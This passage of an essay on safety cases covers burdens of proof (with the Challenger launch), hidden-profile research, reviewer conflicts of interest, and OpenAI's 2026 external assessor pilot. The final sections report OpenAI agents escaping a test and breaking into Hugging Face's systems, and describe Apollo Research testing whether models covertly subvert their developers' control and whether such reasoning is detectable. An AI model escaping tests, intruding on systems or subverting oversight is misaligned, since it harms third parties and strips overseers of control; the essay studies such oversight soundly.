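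Others doubt that the bias is specific to safety cases. In a mailing-list debate among safety engineers, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin asked why, if the problem was so serious, it did not affect the engineers who approve designs in American civil aviation, where the rules do not centre on a safety case (Ladkin 2014, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*). A message in a later thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, adds that some companies present the same argument for the same equipment whether or not the rules centre on a safety case. Its writer knew assessors from both kinds of regime and saw no systematic difference in how they worked. He did think regulations could create bias, citing a software standard with weak requirements for showing that a program is "proven in use". The assumption that the Nimrod was safe after 30 years of flying is an informal version of the "proven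 in use" argument.

These are the impressions of experienced people, and an assessor may be badly placed to notice a bias that he shares. Still, they show that the criticism lacks comparative evidence. Leveson's claim implies that regulators working from safety cases would wrongly conclude that a system is safe more often than regulators who check that a developer has taken specified measures. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), from the same debate, allows that this may be true but objects to calling it confirmation bias. Showing that it is true would require error rates under both regimes, and the debaters had none to offer. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) also lacks this comparison. It reports research showing that a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce. That is a reason to trust any one case less, but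 it does not establish that checklists or hazard analyses are less prone to the bias.

A more direct response is to ask someone else to argue the opposite. DeepMind's external reviewers did this when they wrote counter-cases against its scheming argument. Some AI researchers propose that reviewers read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, beside every safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the term originally meant a replacement for the safety case, as it did for Haddon-Cave. This objection to the term doesn't undermine the idea, because a second writer who is asked to argue that the system is dangerous has no reason to explain the failures away.

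### Whether safety cases improve decisions

British regulators first formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965, and the method has since spread to railways, cars, military aircraft and radioactive waste. Its spread is poor evidence that it works. Industries that adopt safety cases usually also have strong regulators and experienced engineers, so nobody can tell from their accident rates which of these made them safer. Accident inquiries are also poor evidence, because they miss the cases that succeed. Haddon-Cave could show in detail how one safety case failed, but nobody holds an inquiry when a safety case prevents a crash by leading a team to move a fuel pipe.

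William Greenwell, John Knight and colleagues examined real safety arguments for faulty reasoning. They used what they found, together with a survey of general fallacies, to build a list for engineers with no training in logic. The list includes circular arguments and the omission of key evidence. Their work establishes that professionals make such mistakes in safety cases they mean to rely on, but leaves open whether a reviewer would have made a better decision from the same evidence without the argument. When a fallacy is written down, somebody can at least catch it.

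NASA has funded reviews of the wider question of whether safety cases work. One, led by David Rinehart and published in 2017, used the literature and interviews with practitioners to collect the claimed benefits of safety cases and the evidence for and against each. Habli and colleagues cite it for the proponents' claims, and say that nobody has established whether most safety activities, including safety cases, are effective or worth their cost. Because researchers also knew little about what safety experts thought of the method, *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) examined practitioners' views. Such surveys can show whether engineers find a safety case useful, but engineers can be satisfied with a flawed one, as the Nimrod's project team was.

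Experiments are even rarer. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* observes that people who propose ways of calculating confidence in a safety case seldom test them by controlled experiment or against past cases. They usually offer one example in which the answer looks plausible. That criticism concerns only the calculations, but researchers could also test safety cases as a whole. They could give two groups of reviewers the same evidence about several systems, some sound and some with known faults. One group would get the evidence as a structured argument, and the other as plain reports and a hazard list. Researchers could then compare how many faults each group found and how many sound systems it rejected. A third group could receive the argument along with a critique of it. This experiment would test whether reading a safety case helps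 reviewers. Testing the benefit advocates stress most, that writing a safety case early makes engineers change the design, would take a much longer study.

Because the evidence is so thin, the case for requiring written safety arguments rests mainly on reasoning about incentives and on the findings of inquiries. Both support simple precautions more strongly than they support the method as a whole. For example, a reviewer can count the unresolved hazards, and a decision-maker can refuse to sign until named people confirm that they have read the reports, whether or not a safety case is the best way to present the evidence.

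### Safety cases for health software

England's National Health Service already requires a written safety case for health software, including products that use AI. Standard DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the hospital or other organisation that uses the product. Each must keep a hazard log, produce a clinical safety case report and appoint a senior clinician to take responsibility for the work. A manufacturer may show that its software reads scans accurately, but only the hospital can show that a doctor will see the result in time. The military manual makes a similar division between an aircraft that is safe to operate and a crew that operates it safely.

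Counting the products that comply with these standards shows which ones have no safety case, and a hospital can treat that as a reason not to buy. But a product with a safety case may still be unsafe. The Nimrod, for example, would have been counted as compliant after 2005. An auditor therefore has to open the hazard log and see how many entries are still open, who accepted the remaining risks, and whether clinicians who use the software helped write the log. The date also matters, because a hazard log for AI software can become outdated as soon as the supplier changes the underlying model. Haddon-Cave found a similar problem in safety cases that described ageing aircraft as originally designed.

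## Who must prove what, and how objections are heard

When a supplier's hazard log is half finished, a hospital still has to decide whether to use the software, even though the evidence doesn't show whether it is safe or dangerous. A burden of proof is a rule for such cases that sets who must show what, and which decision follows if nobody succeeds.

### Two defaults

If a case is unresolved, the rule "hold back unless shown safe" keeps the model unreleased, while "deploy unless shown dangerous" allows its release. The two rules agree when the evidence is clear. In the running example, a reviewer might accept a pass on the 90% accurate test as showing safety and a fail as showing danger. The rules disagree about an untested model, which is still 20% likely to be dangerous.

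Suppose developers can produce a usable test result for only half of their models. Of every 100 models, 50 have no result, and of those, 40 are safe and 10 are dangerous.

| Rule | Safe models held back | Dangerous models released | Value to the public per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back unless shown safe | 44 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Deploy unless shown dangerous | 4 | 11 | −0.23 |

Both rules lead to the same decisions on the tested models, so they differ only on the other 50. If those are released, the public gains 40 and loses 90. A party with an *L* of 3 would gain 40 and lose only 30, so it would prefer the second rule. A party's better default is the choice it would make with no evidence, which depends on its stakes and on the starting probability. If a minor update to a well-tried model is only 2% likely to be dangerous, even the public should want it released unless somebody finds a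 problem.

A burden of proof sets the default decision for when reviewers are undecided. They would never be undecided if they could always put a number on the danger and compare it with their threshold, but few have such a number. The default also stops them from counting an unfinished inquiry as a favourable one, as the Nimrod project team did with a hazard that nobody had assessed.

The default also affects how much evidence is produced, because a developer with little to lose will test a model only if it can't release it without test results. Outsiders who had to prove danger would usually lack access to the model. It makes sense to put the burden of proof on the party that can most easily find out whether the model is dangerous.

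### The night before the Challenger launch

A burden of proof can also shift without anyone deciding that it should. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by William Rogers, documented one such case almost minute by minute.

NASA's written procedure put the burden of proof on those who wanted to launch. Contractors certified that their parts were ready, and the certificates passed up through project managers and the shuttle programme's manager to headquarters. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, heard that the next morning's launch temperature would be about 26 degrees Fahrenheit (−3°C). Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the booster's segments against hot gas. On the coldest previous launch, the rings had been at 53 degrees (12°C), and more soot had escaped past the main ring than on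 any other flight.

In a teleconference that evening, the engineer Roger Boisjoly told NASA that cold rubber would be slower to seal the joint. He compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. His evidence had an obvious weakness, because soot had also got past a ring on a launch at 75 degrees. Boisjoly replied that there had been much less soot on that launch and it was not as black. When someone asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, had been trying since October to get data on how well cold rubber springs back.

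Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53 degrees. George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was appalled but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, and that it might force NASA to wait until April.

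Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took thirty. Boisjoly and Thompson made their case again with photographs and a sketch, and stopped when they saw nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers then reversed the recommendation. They told NASA that the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and that Thiokol recommended launching. Challenger broke apart soon after lift-off the next morning, killing its crew of seven.

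Under NASA's usual rule, inconclusive data would have been a reason to wait. Lund testified that he took several days to notice that the burden of proof had shifted. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," he said, and they couldn't. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that nobody could have proved it, since five of the joints held. The engineers could support only the weaker claim that the cold made a failure more likely.

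The case for launching was no stronger. Mulloy cited two tests in which a ring had sealed at 30 degrees, but they used a test device rather than a real joint. The coldest test he knew of that included both the ring and the putty protecting it was at 40 degrees. If the burden of proof had stayed where NASA's procedure put it, nobody could have met it for a launch at 26 degrees.

The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reports that NASA officials told the commission the engineers' data "didn't hold together". Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, Hardy thought that everyone had been free to speak, and Mason said that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. NASA was right to question the data, because finding soot at both 53 and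 75 degrees is weak evidence about the effect of temperature, but the mistake was to treat a weak argument for waiting as a reason to launch.

### How much an objector should have to show

The requirement to give arguments must also cover objections, so that reviewers can't hide good results. But a rule that demanded as much proof from objectors as from proposers would silence people like Boisjoly, who had little evidence but hid none of it.

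In the running example, an objector should need much less than proof of danger. After a model passes its test, the odds that it is dangerous are 1 to 36. The public prefers to wait when the probability of danger is above 0.10, which corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. An observation four times as likely to come from a dangerous model as from a safe one is therefore enough to reach that limit. A researcher who has seen the model behave oddly when it seemed to think nobody was watching might have evidence that strong. To show that the model is more likely dangerous than safe, she would need evidence 36 times as likely to come from a dangerous model. To be 95% sure, she would need evidence 684 times as likely. A decision-maker who asks her to prove danger is asking for far more evidence than the public needs to prefer waiting. However, at the limit, nine out of ten of the models held back are safe.

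The strength of an objection also depends on how many people reviewed the model. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 5% chance of noticing something odd about a safe model and a 20% chance with a dangerous one. If the only reviewer objects, the risk from a model that passed its test reaches the public's limit. If only one of twenty reviewers objects, the model is probably safer than it seemed before, because a dangerous model would usually have worried several of them. Reviewers should therefore also report when they find nothing. At Thiokol a count would have helped the objectors, since Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room had spoken in favour of launching.

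An objector who has only a suspicion also needs a way to turn it into evidence. Suppose her observation is six times as likely to come from a dangerous model, which puts the probability of danger at 0.14. Releasing the model would now be worth −0.43 to the public on average, and holding it back for good is worth 0. Running a second, independent 90% accurate test and releasing the model only if it passes is worth 0.64, so the public would accept the delay if it did less than 0.64 of harm. Boisjoly asked for this kind of work well before the launch, in a memo reproduced by the Online Ethics Center. He wanted a team to give the joint top priority and warned that NASA could otherwise lose a flight. A right to ask for tests could also be used to delay a release forever, so an objector should name in advance the result that would satisfy her.

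The remaining protection is to send the final decision-maker every objection together with a written reply. Mulloy's manager, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to tell the officials above him about the teleconference. Marshall's director heard the next morning that Thiokol had raised a concern and that the two sides had resolved it. Four senior officials, including the launch director, testified that they had not known Thiokol objected, and the launch director said he would not have launched if he had known about the 53-degree limit. Near the end of the call, Reinartz had asked whether anyone disagreed with Thiokol's new recommendation, and nobody spoke. NASA's managers took the silence as agreement, but Thiokol's managers had never polled their engineers. OpenAI already requires written dissents in its reviews.

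A written reply is also easier to check for relevance. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, argued that the motor was qualified only down to 40 degrees. Mulloy answered that the limit applied to the propellant's average temperature, which was 55. McDonald called that asinine because the propellant was so large and well insulated that several hours at 100 below zero would cool it by only a few degrees. On Mulloy's reading, NASA could launch in almost any weather. Anyone who read the exchange on paper could have seen that Mulloy's answer had nothing to do with the seals.

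### Vetoes without reasons

Even if weak objections should count, there is a reason to make reviewers explain them. Without explanations, nobody could tell a reviewer with real evidence from one with an *L* above 36, who would block every model. Letting reviewers say no without explaining themselves might be simpler, and it would protect someone whose experience tells her that something is wrong before she can say what, but it would equally protect the reviewer who blocks everything.

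Good models are more likely to be blocked when more people hold a veto. If each person wrongly blocks 5% of good models, independently of the others, five people together block 23% and ten block 40%. When a veto holder gives no reasons, the developer doesn't know what to fix, and other reviewers can't check whether the next model has the same fault. She can also trade her veto easily, because she never has to explain why she dropped it.

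A veto also doesn't always hold when it matters. Hardy had said he wouldn't launch over Thiokol's objection, so Thiokol in effect had a veto that evening, but it gave the veto up within a few hours under pressure from its main customer. Its managers argued that a ring had still sealed after engineers cut large pieces out of it, and that there was a second ring behind the first. But Mulloy later said that the tests on damaged rings had taken place at ordinary temperatures. If Thiokol had been required to explain in writing what had changed since Lund's recommendation, its managers would have had to admit that they had no new evidence about the cold.

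A temporary hold avoids most of these problems. A reviewer could stop a release for a fixed period on suspicion alone, and the hold would lapse unless she used the time to give reasons or request a specific test.

### Groups that overlook what one member knows

Weak evidence is more useful when people combine it. Suppose a model has passed its test, and each of four reviewers has independently seen a different warning sign. Each sign is twice as likely to come from a dangerous model as from a safe one. Each reviewer alone puts the probability of danger at 0.05 and would deploy. Combining the four signs raises the probability to 0.31, three times the public's limit. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because the group can identify the best choice only by pooling what each member knows.

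In the classic experiment, reported in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), groups of four students chose among three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, four bad and four neutral, while each of his two rivals had four good, four bad and eight neutral. In some groups, every member read everything. In others, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, a different two for each person, so the group as a whole still had all the information.

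Candidate A was chosen by 83% of the 18 groups whose members had read everything, but by only 18% of the 38 groups whose information was divided among members, even though the researchers had warned everyone that their colleagues might know different things. Discussion tended to reinforce first impressions. In the condition that favoured candidate B, support for B rose from 61% of members before the discussion to 75% after it. Afterwards, members of the divided groups remembered more of the chosen candidate's good points, most of which they had all known from the start.

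Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help, so they gave some groups information that split their members between the two weaker candidates. The disagreement made no significant difference. All seven of the divided groups that chose the best candidate had at least two members who already preferred him. This suggests that a review panel needs someone who actually suspects danger, because members who argue over two versions of a release plan may never consider waiting.

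Later research has confirmed the pattern. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a meta-analysis of 65 such studies by Lu and colleagues, which found that groups were eight times less likely to find the best option when the information was divided. Larger groups talked for longer, but mostly about what everyone already knew. *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, by Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, combined 72 studies of 4,795 groups and found that teams that shared more performed better, with a correlation of 0.42. The link was stronger for facts that only one member held (0.50) than for general openness (0.32). It was much weaker for objective measures of performance, such as profits (0.21), than for people's ratings (0.51), so part of the overall correlation may reflect raters' impressions.

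Teams shared more information when their members were alike and when more of them could have found the answer alone, which is when sharing matters least. A panel of specialists from different fields is in the opposite position. Teams also shared more when their discussion was structured, for instance by instructions to go through all the information before deciding. How people understand their task matters too. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992), students read a murder mystery in which the critical clues were divided among them. Of the groups that believed they had enough evidence to solve the case, 67% named the culprit, compared with 35% of those that believed they didn't and had to use their judgement. A chair could ask a panel to find the fault in a model instead of asking whether its members feel comfortable with the release. However, a safety review may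 not have a right answer in its file, as the students' mystery did.

### Appointed critics and real dissenters

A group without a dissenter can appoint one. In devil's advocacy, someone is assigned to criticise the proposal. In dialectical inquiry, part of the group builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the two sides debate. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, compared both methods with ordinary consensus-seeking. Groups using either method produced significantly better recommendations than their members did individually, on average, but consensus groups did not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that both methods had also outperformed expert advice that nobody was assigned to challenge.

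In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate chose better than groups in free discussion when information was divided among members, but they also had more personal conflict, which could make the decision harder to carry out. The paper predicts a smaller gain when the best option is better hidden, and recommends using a devil's advocate only in teams already used to criticism.

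An appointed critic also seems to be a weaker check than a person who actually disagrees. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members had privately preferred the same option, and in others one member disagreed. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. Real disagreement did more than the appointed critic to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their preference. The experiment measured what information people sought, and better information doesn't guarantee a better decision. The finding is consistent with *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups*, in which Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues had groups of three choose a professor. Groups gave more consideration to facts that only one member knew when a minority had disagreed beforehand.

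The participants could see who was playing a role. A colleague assigned to criticise a release may stop when the meeting ends, and the others can discount what she says. A company that wants real dissent has to choose reviewers before they agree with one another, for example by asking each to write down a view before hearing the product team. If nobody disagrees, appointing a critic is still better than leaving the proposal unchallenged.

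### Two advocates or one investigator

People in these experiments are given their information, but in a deployment review somebody has to find it. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, showed why hiring two partisans, one for each side, can be cheaper than paying one neutral investigator to look at both.

Suppose a model is on restricted release, and the company could widen access, withdraw the model or keep access restricted. There are two searches, one for evidence in favour of wider access and one for evidence of danger. Each search costs the investigator 1 and finds something with probability 0.3. If only one search finds evidence, the company widens access or withdraws the model accordingly. If both do, or neither does, access stays restricted. The company can't see how hard anyone searched, so it can base pay only on the decision.

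A neutral investigator who is paid for a change in access has little reason to make the second search. One search leads to a change 30% of the time. Two searches do so 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7), because evidence on one side can cancel evidence on the other. The second search adds only 12 percentage points, so the reward must be at least 1/0.12, or 8.3, to make it worthwhile. The investigator then collects 3.5 on average for work that cost 2. More generally, if a search succeeds with probability *x*, the reward must be at least

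1 / (*x*(1 − 2*x*))

and once *x* reaches one half, no reward is large enough.

Now suppose the company hires one person to argue for wider access and another to argue for withdrawal, and pays each only if their side wins. Each wins 21% of the time after searching and never without searching, so a reward of 4.8 is enough to make searching worthwhile. The company pays each person 1 on average, or 2 in total, which just covers the cost of the work. Investigators no longer undo their own earlier success by finding evidence for the other side, because a different person looks for that evidence.

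The neutral investigator also has a reason to hide evidence. If she finds evidence on both sides and shows all of it, access stays as it is and she earns nothing, so she would do better to show only one side. Two advocates would together show both sides, because each would present the evidence that favors their own.

The result depends on paying people according to which decision is made. A company that could verify the work, for example through a register of tests, could instead pay a neutral investigator for each search. *Partisan Advocates* extends the model to contracts that can also reward information, and still finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones, especially when each argues for one side.

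The two advocates must also be able to search equally well. Suppose the critic has little access to the model and finds evidence only 5% of the time, while the developer's advocate succeeds 30% of the time. The critic then needs a reward of about 29, compared with 3.5 for the developer's advocate. Giving the critic the same access would cut the reward she needs to 4.8.

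## Reviewers with a stake and reviewers without one

Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates have a stake only in winning the argument. Reviewers can also have a stake in the model itself, for example because they own shares in the developer or because people it harms could sue them. Organisations use two opposite kinds of rules to handle this. Some give reviewers and decision-makers something to lose if a deployment goes wrong, through signatures, liability, deferred pay, insurance, or seats for people the model might harm. Others remove what they could gain, through recusal, disclosure or a ban on owning shares.

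Giving reviewers a stake makes those who would otherwise ignore the harm from a deployment take it into account, but it can also make them so afraid of blame that they block everything. Reviewers with no stake are protected from the influence of the developer's money, but they have little reason to spend a weekend reading test reports.

### Giving people something to lose

Deferred pay is easy to get wrong. Suppose an executive earns a bonus of $100,000 for launching a model, and the company cancels the bonus if the model proves dangerous. She also gets nothing if she holds the model back, so she gains on average by launching unless she is certain it is dangerous. To make her hold back whenever the probability of danger exceeds the public's threshold of 0.10, the company must also be able to take back $900,000 that she would keep if she held back, such as pay from earlier years. If the company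 would trace the harm to her only half the time, and she keeps the bonus otherwise, that amount rises to $1.9 million.

The opposite mistake is to expose reviewers mainly to blame. Suppose a safety engineer who has to approve the launch in writing gets $10,000 if it goes well and loses a career worth $500,000 if it goes badly. Her *L* is 50 and her threshold is 2%, so she refuses even a model that passed the 90% accurate test and has a 2.7% chance of being dangerous. Reviewers who share the losses must also share some of the gains.

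A signature mainly discourages lying. Since 2002, American law has required the chief executives of listed companies to certify their financial reports, and one who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison. An executive who honestly misjudged the accounts has not committed that crime. A similar signature on a safety case would do little about an executive who sincerely underrates a danger, but it could still help, because even a modest penalty for lying can be enough to keep a developer honest.

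Liability gives the company a stake. California sued OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, and according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general cited about 80 incidents as evidence of a "loss of control". But a company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of liability weakens as the possible harm grows.

Insurance can replace the distant risk of a lawsuit with a premium that the developer pays before launch. Suppose the developer must insure the public's full loss of 9, and an insurer charges the expected cost. After a passed test the premium is 0.24, well below the expected gain of 0.97, so the developer launches. The premium is 6.2 against a gain of 0.31 after a failed test, and 1.8 against 0.8 without a test, so the developer doesn't launch in either case. The insurer also has a reason to ask for the test report and to charge more without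 one. If the policy covers only a tenth of the loss, the premium for an untested model falls to 0.18 and the developer launches without testing. Insurers usually cap what they will pay, so insurance does least to prevent the largest disasters.

The most direct way to bring in the stakes of people who might be harmed is to give them seats on the panel. The aircrew at RAF Kinloss would have had good reason to ask about the hot ducts. These members need to see the evidence as well as have a vote. They may also gain less from a launch than the public as a whole. Someone who bears a risk without using the product could have an *L* far above 36, and would then vote against every model.

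### A stake in revenue and a stake in the outcome

A consultant who earns a fee for each launch has a stake in the developer's revenue, but it doesn't make her careful. She gains as much from a dangerous launch as from a safe one, so no probability of danger would make her prefer to wait. If she had a stake in the outcome, she would gain when the model is safe and lose when it is dangerous.

Shares fall somewhere between the two. Suppose a reviewer owns $1 million of the developer's shares, and a successful launch would raise their value by 10%. She can lose at most $1 million, so her *L* can't exceed 10, just above the public's 9, and it reaches 10 only if a disaster would destroy the company. If a disaster would cut the share price by 20%, her *L* is 2. If she expects a successful launch to double the company's value, her *L* is at most 1, however many people the model could hurt. Shares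 in a fast-growing AI company are therefore a poor substitute for a stake in the outcome. She might also sell them before any harm comes to light.

When a reviewer recuses herself from decisions that affect her finances, her stake no longer influences them, but her colleagues may also lose what she knows. If she alone has seen a test result, she can give up her vote and still hand over the report, because her colleagues can read it without having to trust her.

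A reviewer who discloses her interest stays on the review, and others can discount what she says. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested whether people discount enough. Participants guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had a better view of it. Advisers who were paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20, or about $24 if the guessers were told about this incentive. The guessers discounted the disclosed advice too little, and their guesses were less accurate than when they didn't know about the conflict. The advisers may have felt freer to exaggerate once the guessers had been warned. A reviewer who discloses that she has consulted for the developer should therefore still have to show her evidence.

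### Who picks, pays and checks the auditor

The best field evidence on conflicts of interest among auditors comes from Gujarat, in western India, where industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution for the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year randomised trial with the regulator, published as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). It covered 473 plants, of which 233 moved to a new system. The researchers changed several things at once:

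- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so plants could no longer choose them.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate they were.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution. In the repeat measurements, 59% did. Even if every reported violation was real, 52 of every 93 plants the auditors cleared (56%) were over the limit. A clean audit therefore lowered the probability of a violation by at most three percentage points.

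Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely plants differ), mostly because the worst polluters cut back.

Because the reforms came as a package, the trial can't establish how much each contributed. A developer that stops paying its assessors but still chooses them has adopted only part of the package. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because anyone with the right equipment can remeasure the smoke from a chimney, but two competent teams may disagree about whether a model is deceptive. Gujarat had enough auditors to assign them at random, whereas few organisations can examine the most advanced models. Plant owners also had reason to fear the regulator that read the audits.

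### Financial ties on drug committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on new drugs, and many of those experts have worked for drug companies. Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) compared the experts' financial interests with their votes, using data on 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011.

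Members with ties only to the company seeking approval had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour compared with members without ties. For those who sat on advisory boards only for that company, the odds were 4.97 times as high. If a member without ties would vote yes half the time, these ratios imply 60% and 83% chances of a yes vote. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors did not differ significantly from members without ties.

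Pham-Kanter's study was observational, so it can't establish that the money changed anyone's vote. Companies may prefer to hire experts who already like their drugs. Either explanation is a reason to keep such experts from dominating a panel. Panel size also matters. On a panel of eleven where the other members each vote yes half the time, replacing one neutral member with someone who votes yes 83% of the time raises the chance of a majority from 50% to 58%. On a panel of three, it rises to 67%. In a 2006 study, Peter Lurie and colleagues examined 221 drug committee meetings and found that excluding members with conflicts would not have changed the majority's verdict at any of them. AI review panels tend to be smaller, so one member's ties could matter more.

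Most people who understand AI systems have worked with some developer, so a company that excluded everyone with a tie might be left with reviewers who can't follow the evidence. The finding about members with several ties suggests that researchers who have worked with several competing developers may be safer choices than those who have advised only one.

### Google's council of 2019

Google announced an external AI ethics council, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, on 26 March 2019 and closed it on 4 April. Kent Walker, a senior vice president, wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) that its eight members would meet four times that year to discuss hard questions raised by Google's AI principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions, but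 Walker's announcement gave the members no vote on any product.

Google chose the council's members itself. They included academics in economics, computer science and philosophy, a former diplomat, the head of a drone company, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research organisation. More than 2,000 people signed a letter from Google employees demanding James's removal because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, withdrew from the council, while Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, defended her decision to stay. James later wrote in the *Washington Post* that she had wanted to help and had met hostility. When Google ended the council, it said the group could not function as intended in the current environment.

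The dispute was about who deserved a seat on the council, and it began before the council had reviewed anything. The council had no defined decision to make, so people had little basis for judging its members beyond whether they deserved a seat. Their ability to assess a facial recognition system, for example, would have mattered more if Google had promised to submit one to them. Google's employees, who would build the products under discussion, had no part in choosing the members.

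Neither the members nor Google had much reason to keep the council going, either, because both stood to gain mainly reputation, which the controversy put at risk. Fixed terms, a published selection method and a duty for Google to answer the council's advice would have made it harder to abandon, though they might not have settled the argument over James.

### Trustees without shares

Anthropic took a more durable approach to removing financial interests. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes five trustees who own no shares in the company and elect some of its directors, with the number they elect growing over time to a majority of the board. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, so the company's managers don't control reappointment.

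Two of the first five trustees left because of their other work. Jason Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts with the policy work of RAND, the research organisation he led. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. A ban on owning shares wouldn't have covered either conflict, because a trustee's other employer can have interests that the company affects.

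The trustees don't gain when Anthropic's share price rises after a launch. They would also bear little of the harm from a dangerous model, apart from damage to their reputations and whatever they suffered as members of the public. They therefore have to care about the outcome for its own sake. To find such people, Anthropic looked for strong character and an understanding of AI's risks, which are harder for outsiders to check than shareholdings. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the trust without the trustees' consent.

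### The assessors inside OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Anthropic had just made a similar commitment. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

Later that month OpenAI published the principles it wanted assessors to follow. They included time for the developer to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. In November it admitted four organisations on different terms:

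| Assessor | What it examines | Time and access | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; agreed models, periods and questions | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | That run only; a second study, of monitoring, still under discussion | Its findings |
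| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models | A report, but nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Researchers working at OpenAI with Goodfire's own tools | Some findings; its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its answers. It is one part of training.

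Apollo's assignment has the clearest connection to a safety case. OpenAI asked it to test four claims, which thezvi quotes: training did not give models an incentive for subversion, strong tests do not elicit subversion, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Subversion here means undermining developers' means of aligning or controlling a model or its successors. Apollo will cover the claim about training in its first report and the other three in a second.

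Its researchers can see relevant code, training data and records of reinforcement learning, and can question versions of a model saved during training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research earlier described three levels of access to training: questioning saved versions of the model, inspecting the data that shaped it, and reviewing developers' decisions during training. The pilot offers something from each level, since OpenAI also promised records of its interventions in training. The access is limited more by how much of the company's work it covers.

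That constraint matters because a clean result from one part of training is weak evidence about the rest. Suppose there is a 20% chance that OpenAI's training rewarded subversion at some point, equally likely to be in any of five stages. If an assessor who would always spot the problem inspects one stage and finds nothing, the probability falls only to 17%. After three clean stages it is 9%, just below the public's limit of 10%. If OpenAI knew where the problem was and chose which stage to open, a clean result would provide no evidence that the claim was true. Narrow access can still reveal a failure, because finding a problem in a single stage would disprove the claim.

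The same issue led to a public dispute in early December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial offer and was trying to influence decisions while talks continued. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Chen said that assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, its transcripts and monitors, and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused. Nightingale, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

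### How far the terms fall short of the pledge

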